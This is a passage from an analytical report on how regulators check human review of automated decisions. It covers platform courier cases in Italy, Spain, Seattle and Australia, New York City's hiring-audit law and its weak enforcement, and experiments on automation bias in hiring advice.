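Authorities would gain most from comparing what a company tells each of them. To defeat a claim under Article 22, a platform has to show that its staff look closely at how individual couriers behave, but to defeat a claim about employment status, it has to show that it does not supervise them. Foodinho told the data protection authority both that couriers were free to choose their slots and that an operations team examined their conduct. Both claims can be true, but an authority that sees only one cannot test it against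 the other.

The authorities also have different remedies. Social security officials can recover contributions, a labour court can return a courier to work, and an administrator can monitor a company from inside for months. Under the 2016 law, the administrator reports to the judge every three months. Such reports would have made compliance with the data protection authority's order much easier to verify, even if they had covered only how often staff reopened accounts.

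### Gaps, repeated work and conflicting demands

The same arrangement can leave a breach uninvestigated, because each authority can investigate Glovo thoroughly within its own remit and assume that another is responsible for checking human review. The €450 million claim shows how seriously Spain takes misclassification, but not whether anyone there has checked who closes accounts.

Authorities that pursue the same platform can easily duplicate each other's work. Within about three and a half years, the data protection authority, the Carabinieri and the competition authority each examined Foodinho, two of them with help from specialist units of the financial police. All three needed to understand at least part of how its algorithm manages couriers. Some repetition is useful as a check. But skilled investigators are scarce, and a later team should not have to work out again how the algorithm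 scores couriers.

Meeting one authority's demands can also make it harder to meet another's. Glovo's plan for the prosecutors includes checks on account holders, because people rent out accounts to workers who cannot open their own. Facial recognition is an obvious way to carry out these checks at scale, but the data protection authority has banned it at Foodinho. Glovo can still comply with both by having staff check documents. But a company in a hurry to satisfy a prosecutor may add a new automated block, and then need new human reviewers to deal with its mistakes.

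In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine whether a company breached the GDPR if it needs to do so to decide its own case. It must consult the data protection authority, however, and may not depart from a decision that authority has already taken. A labour authority could reasonably follow the same method, although the Court was not ruling on labour law.

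Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also limits parallel enforcement, because it forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The ban can cover administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal. In the 2022 *bpost* case, which concerned a Belgian postal company, the EU's Court of Justice allowed two authorities to bring proceedings over the same facts if the law makes this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate.

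Glovo's cases mostly avoid this problem because unpaid contributions, low pay and missing human review are different facts. Pierre is under criminal investigation in both Barcelona and Milan, but over different couriers. The risk is greater if two authorities fine a platform for the same untrained reviewer.

### How the Platform Work Directive divides the work

The Directive makes it more likely that several authorities will pursue the same platform, because it brings human oversight into a law that labour authorities also enforce. Under Article 24, data protection authorities monitor the application of Articles 7 to 11 as far as data protection is concerned. These articles cover limits on the use of workers' data, risk assessments, transparency, human oversight and review on request.

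Other national authorities, usually including labour inspectorates, will supervise the remaining rules, which include the presumption of employment, the duty to assess how automated systems affect workers' health and safety, and the consultation of workers' representatives. Member states set the penalties for breaking these rules. For large platforms, this could reverse the pattern at Glovo, because the authority in charge of human review could fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover, while a labour inspectorate might only be able to impose much smaller fines.

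Suppose a platform gives each reviewer ten seconds per case and disciplines those who take longer. The data protection authority could find that no human really takes the decisions. The labour inspectorate could find that the pressure on reviewers endangers their health, or that the platform has unlawfully punished staff for overruling the software. If neither authority knows about the other's case, they may both investigate, or each may wait for the other. Under the one-stop shop, the data protection side of the case may also go to an authority abroad while the labour side stays with the domestic inspectorate.

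Article 24 covers some of this, because its duty to exchange information extends to what the authorities obtain in inspections. This gives a labour inspector a legal basis to receive the logs that a data protection authority has copied. The article has no rules on which authority goes first, who decides when they disagree, or how they should add up their fines.

Outside such special rules, the legal basis for regulators in different fields to share information is less certain. On 17 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to propose a clear one. The request covers confidential information for use in enforcement, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB calls for legal basis for cross-regulatory information sharing* (2026). The Board's chair, Anu Talus, said that "practical challenges" had arisen under the EU's new digital laws, including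 those on online services and digital markets, according to Figueiredo's *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says* (2026).

The EDPB also offers authorities a model agreement, the *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*. Such agreements can settle who contacts whom, but they cannot authorise an official to share a file that the law keeps secret. The missing legal basis for sharing files also matters for fines, because the *bpost* conditions require authorities to coordinate. A platform fined twice could argue that the authorities had failed to coordinate, and the authorities might have to reply that they were not allowed to share the evidence.

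For platform work, governments could close much of this gap by writing Article 24 into national law. On 1 December 2026, the day before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

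## What audits and compliance counts found in New York City

Most of the European cases began because a worker, a union or a newspaper drew attention to one company, so they are weak evidence about employers that nobody looked at. The evidence from New York City is broader. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, regulates software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers have counted how many employers visibly comply with it, and state auditors have repeated some of the city's checks to see what the city missed.

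The law requires a yearly bias audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates, but only if the software has enough influence on the decision. An employer can therefore avoid all three duties by leaving enough of the decision to a person or by claiming to do so.

### How naming a human takes an employer out of the law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer is covered only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion,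 or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by a person.

Suppose an employer uses software to score each résumé it receives. If the software rejects everyone who scores below 70 and no recruiter reads those résumés, the law applies, even if a manager later interviews the rest and makes the final choice. The law also applies if recruiters read every application but company policy gives the score a weight of 40%, work experience 30% and a writing test 30%, because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If the policy weights all three equally, the employer may hire the same people but needs no audit or notice, as long as it does not use the score to overrule its recruiters.

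Recruiters may not follow the policy. If they have twenty seconds per application and nearly always pick the highest scores, the score outweighs everything else in practice, and the law should apply. Only records of their decisions would show this, and the employer holds them. In Amsterdam, Uber lost on appeal because it could not prove what its reviewers had contributed. A New York employer can decide for itself that its recruiters contribute enough for the law not to apply, and it has to prove this only if DCWP asks.

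The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that an early draft of the rule was narrower than the law. The objection also seems to apply to the final version, since a score that makes up a third of a hiring decision "substantially assists" it in any ordinary sense. DCWP needed some threshold, or employers might have had to audit tools that barely matter, but the one it chose depends on how an employer describes its own procedure.

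### The search for audits on employers' websites

To audit a tool, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". In the rule's worked example, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under a convention in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure.

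For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents as a job seeker would, between 24 October and 9 November 2023. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and threw out the many documents, such as diversity statements, that only looked like bias audits. They also emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

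Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the compliance rate. However, two of the 26 employers that answered the emails supplied audits that the students' searches had missed. At that rate, the other employers would have nearly 30 more, although companies with an audit to show had more reason to reply.

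Even a perfect search could not have measured how many employers broke the law, because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance." The employer may not use such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it. A missing notice may have gone out by email, which the rule allows. But the employer would usually be in breach if the reason is that it has never heard of the law, is using the software while it looks for an auditor, is hiding the results, or has posted them where hardly anyone will look.

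Many employers seem to have decided that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said so. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Several told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that is not enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a score that is the most important of several factors.

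Some employers probably hid their results. The 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before their study began.

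An employer with bad results has a strong reason not to publish them. The city can fine it between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. But a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a federal investigation or a private discrimination suit, which could cost far more. If the city is unlikely to notice a missing audit, a lawyer may reasonably conclude that publishing is riskier.

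By September 2024, a public tracker had found 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since removed them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, thinks many employers were using human involvement as a loophole. Her claim is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from a count of posted audits.

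### What state auditors found when they repeated the city's checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and reviewed DCWP's procedures. They called the city's 311 information line posing as complainants. They also re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had checked, and searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers that DCWP could have pursued.

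DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received hardly any. In September 2024, it told Columbia News Service that it had received none. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports two for the whole audit period.

The test calls suggest one reason for this. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 311 operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate reports that there were 12 calls and that eight went to the state's labor department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software, and DCWP's website did not clearly explain how to file one.

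Twelve calls are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show that DCWP could not treat a lack of phone complaints as a sign of compliance. Better routing would solve only part of the problem. To recognise a violation, a rejected applicant has to know that software scored the application and how much weight the recruiter gave to the score, and applicants usually know neither.

DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. When the state auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Sampling cannot explain the difference, since both reviews covered the same companies. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's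 technology office, although it had arranged to get technical help there.

The 17 findings are potential violations, and several may concern the same company. DCWP might have had good explanations for some of them, but even if it could have explained half, it would still have missed most of the remaining problems.

DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published a bias audit. They were among the few employers that had accepted that the law applied to them and visibly acted on it. The review therefore tested whether DCWP could recognise a defective audit that it already had. It could not have caught an employer that published nothing, and it gives no estimate of how many such employers should have published an audit.

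Most of these summaries of the audit come from consultants and law firms that advise employers and have a commercial interest in warning that enforcement will get tougher. Their figures agree, however, and DCWP had already conceded much of the criticism. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga described DCWP's approach as "education-first".

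### The agency's reply and its new leadership

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its point about resources is fair, but its point about evidence is much weaker because it had so few ways of finding any. It received few complaints, 311 operators sent most of the test complaints elsewhere, and its own reviews missed most of what the state auditors noticed.

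According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to file a complaint, train staff across its divisions, track cases from start to finish, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews, software demonstrations and system documents in its investigations. These methods would help investigators test an employer's claim that a person makes the decisions, since they could watch a recruiter work through a batch of applications.

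DCWP agreed to improve its investigations once it has a case, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It therefore has not agreed to look for violations among employers that have published nothing.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors considered proactive enforcement permissible. The auditors' view seems more convincing, at least for basic checks, because DCWP had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

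Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. In a speech before an October City Council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

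This is a real increase in state capacity, but DCWP's best-known results so far have come under other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reviews the first months and mentions no case under Local Law 144, but it describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. One platform agreed to reinstate as many as 10,000 workers it had allegedly deactivated wrongfully, and DCWP required monthly reports to monitor compliance. DCWP can evidently get strong remedies from platforms when it has a clear rule and records that show whether they followed it. It is much harder to check whether a score counted for more than a recruiter's judgement than to check hourly pay.

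In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described stricter enforcement as a possibility if DCWP carried out the auditors' recommendations.

### Why so few employers appear to comply

The small number of published audits has three possible explanations. Many employers may fall outside the law because they use no scoring software or give it too little weight. Others may be breaking the law by not publishing audits. Weak checking by DCWP may let them do so without consequence.

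Weak checking is the best documented of the three explanations, because the state auditors could compare DCWP's findings with their own on the same companies. But it does not really compete with the other two, because it explains why employers have little to fear from breaking the law, not how many break it. DCWP's procedures would be just as poor if every employer without an audit were lawfully exempt.

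There is some evidence that employers unlawfully withheld audits, mainly from auditors whose clients paid for a report and then kept it private. These accounts are second-hand and include no numbers, so they show that this happens but not how often. The evidence that employers were lawfully exempt comes from the small minority who replied, and nobody has checked their claims. No one can say how many of the 373 employers without a published audit in the Cornell study broke the law and how many were exempt.

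DCWP could find out by taking a random sample of employers that have published nothing and asking what hiring software they use and how their recruiters use the scores. It could then compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions, especially for applicants with low scores but strong experience or test results. If recruiters almost never advance these applicants, the score probably outweighs the other criteria, whatever the company's policy is. Close agreement across all applicants would not be enough to show that the software decides, since a good recruiter and a good tool may prefer the same candidates.

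Legislators could also make most of this unnecessary by covering any system that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, as Wright and colleagues propose. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly covers systems that merely support a decision. American states have taken different approaches. According to Washington Legal Foundation, Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI for covered employment purposes, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notice only if the software's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers there will again have a reason to say that a person made the choice.

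## What deactivation appeals and worker surveys show

Job applicants seldom know when software has rejected them, but couriers who lose an account find out as soon as the app stops working. Seattle and Australia now let couriers contest the decision. Each appeal requires someone to review the case again, so appeals can expose careless first reviews without an inspector having to find them.

### What Seattle can enforce so far

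Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance has applied since 1 January 2025. It covers delivery couriers but not rideshare drivers, who have a separate appeal scheme. It prohibits "unwarranted" deactivations, whether permanent or temporary, and requires each company to give workers a written deactivation policy that is reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test, according to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). One such policy is closing an account solely because of a number derived from customers' ratings. A company may still use ratings if it also considers something else, such as the comments that came with them.

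The company must normally give 14 days' notice before closing an account. For "egregious misconduct", such as endangering a customer, it can act at once but must finish its investigation within 14 days. The worker can see the records behind the decision and should challenge it within 90 days through the company's own procedure. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the worker can sue once the company gives its initial response, or 14 days after submitting the challenge.

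The city's list of workers' rights does not explicitly include review by a human. The closest provision is the company's duty to investigate fairly and objectively before it deactivates anyone, which software could hardly do alone if a courier and a customer disagree about what happened at the door. The city cannot enforce that duty until 1 June 2027, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?* Until then, the office can check only notices, policies, access to records and deadlines. From that date, it can also check whether the investigation was fair, whether the worker probably broke the policy, and whether the penalty was proportionate.

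For now, the city can check whether an investigation took more than 14 days, but not whether anyone weighed the evidence. A platform could satisfy the office with prompt reviews that ignore the evidence. Workers can already sue over the substance, but few couriers who have just lost their income can afford a lawsuit.

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued to block the ordinance shortly before it took effect. They argued that it was too vague and that requiring them to write and share policies on the city's terms violated their freedom of speech. Uber also said that the law would force it to keep unsafe or unreliable couriers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025). A district judge refused to block the ordinance on 31 December 2024, and the appeal court upheld the refusal on 4 March 2026. It held that the ordinance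 regulates the closing of accounts, which is conduct rather than speech. One of the three judges disagreed in part because he or she thought the duty to publish a policy did regulate speech.

The dispute is not over, because the Ninth Circuit ruled only on a preliminary injunction. *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June the city was still urging the court not to revisit the ruling. The court mentioned a stay that the parties had agreed on until the appeals ended, but did not describe its scope, so it is unclear how far the city could enforce the contested provisions against Uber and Instacart in the meantime.

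The results so far are small. In the first 14 months, 249 workers sought information about the law, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). The office helped more than 30 of them get back onto an app and made companies rerun the deactivation process more than 20 times. Its announcement did not mention any payments to deactivated workers. The office's *2025 Year in Review* had already reported more than 30 reactivations, so it probably added few in early 2026.

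About 35,000 people drive for Uber Eats in Seattle. Even if all 249 inquiries had come from these drivers, fewer than one in a hundred would have inquired. The same office has had much more success enforcing its pay rules. In August 2026, Uber Eats agreed to pay nearly $4.4 million to 14,421 workers over alleged underpayment, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Nearly $4.4 Million Returned to Over 14,000 Workers for Uber Eats Violations* (2026). The office is strong enough to recover millions from Uber, but the council has postponed the office's power to judge the merits of deactivation cases.

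### Umair Ayyub and the five permitted considerations

Australia's Fair Work Commission can already judge the merits of a deactivation, under a power it gained from a 2024 law. The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, made under the same law, requires the platform to send a preliminary notice, consider the worker's response and communicate its decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the leading case on what the code requires of the people who consider that response. Umair Ayyub had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra without a recorded complaint about a defective order. Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85% in late 2024 but did not tell him about it until 21 February 2025. Customers and merchants could rate a delivery with a thumbs up or thumbs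 down, and only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating.

Of Ayyub's last 100 rated trips before the preliminary notice, 20 had a negative rating, and nine of those had no explanation. Without those nine, 80 of 91 ratings (88%) would have been positive, which is above the threshold. One merchant had complained that Ayyub had no delivery bag. Ayyub testified that he always used one, and Uber Eats did not challenge this.

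Uber Eats also never disclosed how it measured the rating. It combined a running score, counted from its first notification to the courier, with a requirement of 85% over the last ten rated trips. In practice, a courier needed nine positive ratings out of ten, or 90%, to meet the second requirement. After his final warning, Ayyub's rating rose to 85.7%, but older ratings kept his running score below the threshold.

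Software handled everything up to and including the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then assessed Ayyub's reply, but could consider only five prescribed matters. He had written about parking in Canberra, traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings, none of which was on the list.

People took part in this decision and may have followed their instructions faithfully, but they had no power to act on what Ayyub told them in writing. On 10 April 2026 a Full Bench of three Commission members held that the code requires the operator to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". Uber Eats lost the Canberra case because the reviewers were not free to use his account. The Commission's test is more demanding than the one the Amsterdam appeal court applied in 2023, when an undisputed interview was enough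 for Uber to win on one driver.

The bench ordered Uber Eats to reactivate Ayyub and told the parties to discuss how much lost pay the company owed him. It also criticised the delay in telling him. Uber Eats decided on 3 June 2025 to remove him but did not send the final notice until 8 July, although its automated system had acted quickly at every earlier stage.

The ruling overturned a January 2026 decision against Ayyub and departed from two earlier ones that had found the 85% threshold reasonable. The couriers in those two cases had represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had a lawyer and the support of the Transport Workers' Union. The threshold was probably upheld in the earlier cases partly because nobody had questioned it in enough detail. Any system that relies on individual appeals has this weakness, even if it is cheap and accessible.

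### Who wins in Australia, and how long it takes

Dozens of drivers have brought claims since the law changed, according to a press report republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The total is probably higher, judging by the case numbers. An application made by a driver named Hotak on 9 April 2025 was number 38 for that year, and a later one by Zeeshan Aslam Khan was number 185. If the Fair Work Commission numbers these applications in sequence, it had received at least 185 by the time Khan applied, some time after the end of July. A few are duplicates. Hotak, for example, filed a second application within about two weeks, according to another Commission document.

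Khan lost access to Uber Eats on 29 July 2025 and won reactivation five and a half months later, on 12 January 2026, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). Ayyub, who had to appeal, waited nine months from the final notice. Both waits are long for someone without that income, though much shorter than those of the drivers in Amsterdam. A worker who wins can also recover lost pay. The lawyers Motro and Setter explain that the Full Bench clarified this remedy in Hotak's case.

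Uber lost several of these cases because it had not followed the code. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation because of a breach of the code. Khan won on the same basis, although Uber Eats had removed him over alleged sexual misconduct. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes a driver who got his account back despite more than 15 complaints about safety and conduct.

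These outcomes lend some support to Uber's complaint in Seattle that it has to keep unsafe couriers. A finding that a platform ignored the code does not show that the driver is innocent, and passengers may be at risk if the original complaints were true. Uber's proposed alternative is worse, however. In another Fair Work Commission case, it argued that the code did not apply at all to a driver it had removed for serious misconduct. Under that reading, drivers facing the gravest accusations would have the least protection against false ones. A platform can avoid this problem by suspending a driver in urgent cases and then conducting a review that would withstand scrutiny.

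Platforms win some cases. The Commission rejected one courier's claim because he had not worked regularly for six months, and it would not add together two shorter periods, according to HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim*. In another case, Uber sent a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025 after three complaints about a courier's driving, and removed the courier a week later. According to Fair Work Mate's case summary, *Application by the Applicant*, the Commission found that Uber had complied with the code, so compliance need not take long.

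These cases do not establish a success rate. Published decisions leave out claims that the parties settled or the worker dropped, and the press disproportionately covers cases that Uber lost.

### What workers report

Surveys can reach people who never appealed. In a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, a state with weak labour protections, 40 (nearly a third) had lost access to a platform at least once and 65 said they feared losing access, according to a Human Rights Watch article. In a separate publication on the same survey, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that nearly half of the workers whom apps had "automatically fired" were later cleared of wrongdoing, and thought this suggested a high error rate.

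Nearly half of 40 is at most 19 people. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The full Human Rights Watch report calls the survey "nonprobability", meaning the sample was not random, so no margin of error can be calculated for Texas as a whole. The wording is also a problem, because the organisation describes the same experience as being "cut off" in one place and "automatically fired" in another, but a worker usually cannot tell whether software or a person closed the account. The survey is decent evidence that platforms often remove people and later take them back, but poor evidence about how many of those removals a human had reviewed.

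Campaign surveys have a more serious sampling problem. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* analysed answers from 727 American drivers, all of whom had lost an account in the past five years. It can describe drivers' experience of appealing, but it cannot show how common deactivation is. It probably also overstates how often appeals fail, because drivers who got their accounts back within a day have less reason to answer a campaign survey.

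The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, published a report on deactivation based on survey responses from 341 New York drivers. The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation, called the report's data "erroneous" and suggested that its authors might have been victims of fraud, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. The guild said that its own appeal process had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure. The guild has an interest in a high success rate and can raise it by declining weak cases.

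Uber also told Work-Bites that it limits what it reveals about a complaint so that the driver cannot identify the passenger, a practice it said it had developed with women's safety advocates. Protecting the passenger's identity is a legitimate concern, especially in assault cases, but a driver may then have to answer an accusation without knowing which trip it concerns, and a reviewer can learn little from such a reply.

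In the Dutch authority's 2026 survey, nearly two in five people did not know of their right to human intervention. The survey covered the general public, many of whom have never needed that right. Couriers may be better informed if they belong to a union, or worse informed if they are recent migrants who cannot read the privacy notice. Either way, a law that requires human review of automated decisions only on request is weaker when many people do not know they can ask, and a low number of requests is poor evidence that people are satisfied with the decisions.

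### Reading a reversal rate

Seattle's older scheme for rideshare drivers, which took effect in July 2021, sends deactivation disputes to a panel that includes a neutral third party agreed on by both sides. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on a tool for calculating drivers' lost wages, cites earlier research that found drivers who qualified for representation got 80% of their deactivations overturned between July 2021 and December 2023.

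Uber described its process differently at the time, telling The Columbian in August 2023 that it had "a rigorous evaluation process, controlled by humans". If that was accurate, Uber's reviewers had approved many deactivations that were overturned when challenged. If software had made those decisions, the description was wrong. Uber could object that the 80% applies only to drivers who qualified for help, who may have had the best cases. Washington's current statewide scheme, for example, excludes allegations of assault, harassment and deliberate fraud, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

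Two platforms can have the same 80% reversal rate on appeal even if one wrongly closes far more accounts. Suppose a careful platform closes 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 workers appeal, along with ten who did break the rules, and the reviewer restores the 40. A careless platform also closes 1,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly. Only 80 of those 500 workers appeal, along with 20 rule-breakers, and the reviewer restores the 80. Both reviewers decided every appeal correctly and reversed 80% of the closures they reviewed, but the careful platform leaves ten workers wrongly locked out and the careless one leaves 420.

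A low rate is just as ambiguous, and reversals can have little to do with the facts of the case. Some Australian drivers won because Uber had skipped a step, and a platform may restore an account because contesting the appeal would cost more than the driver is worth to it.

To tell these situations apart, a regulator would need the total number of deactivations, the share that workers appealed, and the reason for each reversal. A reversal based on evidence the platform already held would point to a careless first decision, while one based on something only the worker could supply, such as a dashcam recording, would suggest that the appeal process was working as intended. The regulator would also need an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of deactivations that nobody appealed, because the careless platform's 420 mistakes are all in that group.

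*Deactivation with and without Representation* studies Seattle's rideshare drivers through a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16 of them, and a statistical analysis of about 1,400 verified deactivation cases, so it does not depend only on what drivers remember. For delivery couriers, platforms have had to send the city aggregated data every quarter since July 2025. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* covers the number of active workers and the length of deactivations, which would let the city see whether most deactivations last an hour or a month. The city would still have to open individual files to find out whether anyone had considered the courier's side before the platform closed the account.

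## Whether human reviewers correct the algorithm in experiments

Appeal figures rarely show whether the first reviewer could have caught a mistake, because nobody knows for certain which account closures were mistakes. In experiments, researchers choose which recommendations are wrong or biased, so they can test the assumption behind every human oversight duty, that a person who reviews the software's output will correct its errors. If that assumption is false, a platform could comply fully with the law and still close the wrong accounts.

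### Noticing an error and acting on it

Automation bias, or excessive trust in a computer's output, can make people overlook a problem because the software raised no alert (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). Someone who reviews only flagged accounts is mainly at risk of commission errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name.

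Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, cites a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

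A reviewer who notices an error must also be willing and allowed to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. According to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (AP), the advisers' handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them that "the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. These advisers may have been able to spot a wrong category, but training them to spot more would have achieved little while correcting one could get them into trouble.

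### Two experiments on hiring advice

The most relevant large experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan that then tripled and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the "fair" version left them out.

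In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 from the generic software, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

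The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality had counted, so participants did not have to detect the bias themselves. This group still followed the advice as much as the fair group did.

Neither group followed the software's advice closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of software, rather than automation bias.

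Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair software, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic software, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them.

In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. The second is plausible for the fair software, because people who overrule unbiased advice can reintroduce their own preferences. But participants followed the generic software so loosely that they probably reduced its bias toward men, so they were a poor safeguard but perhaps better than none.

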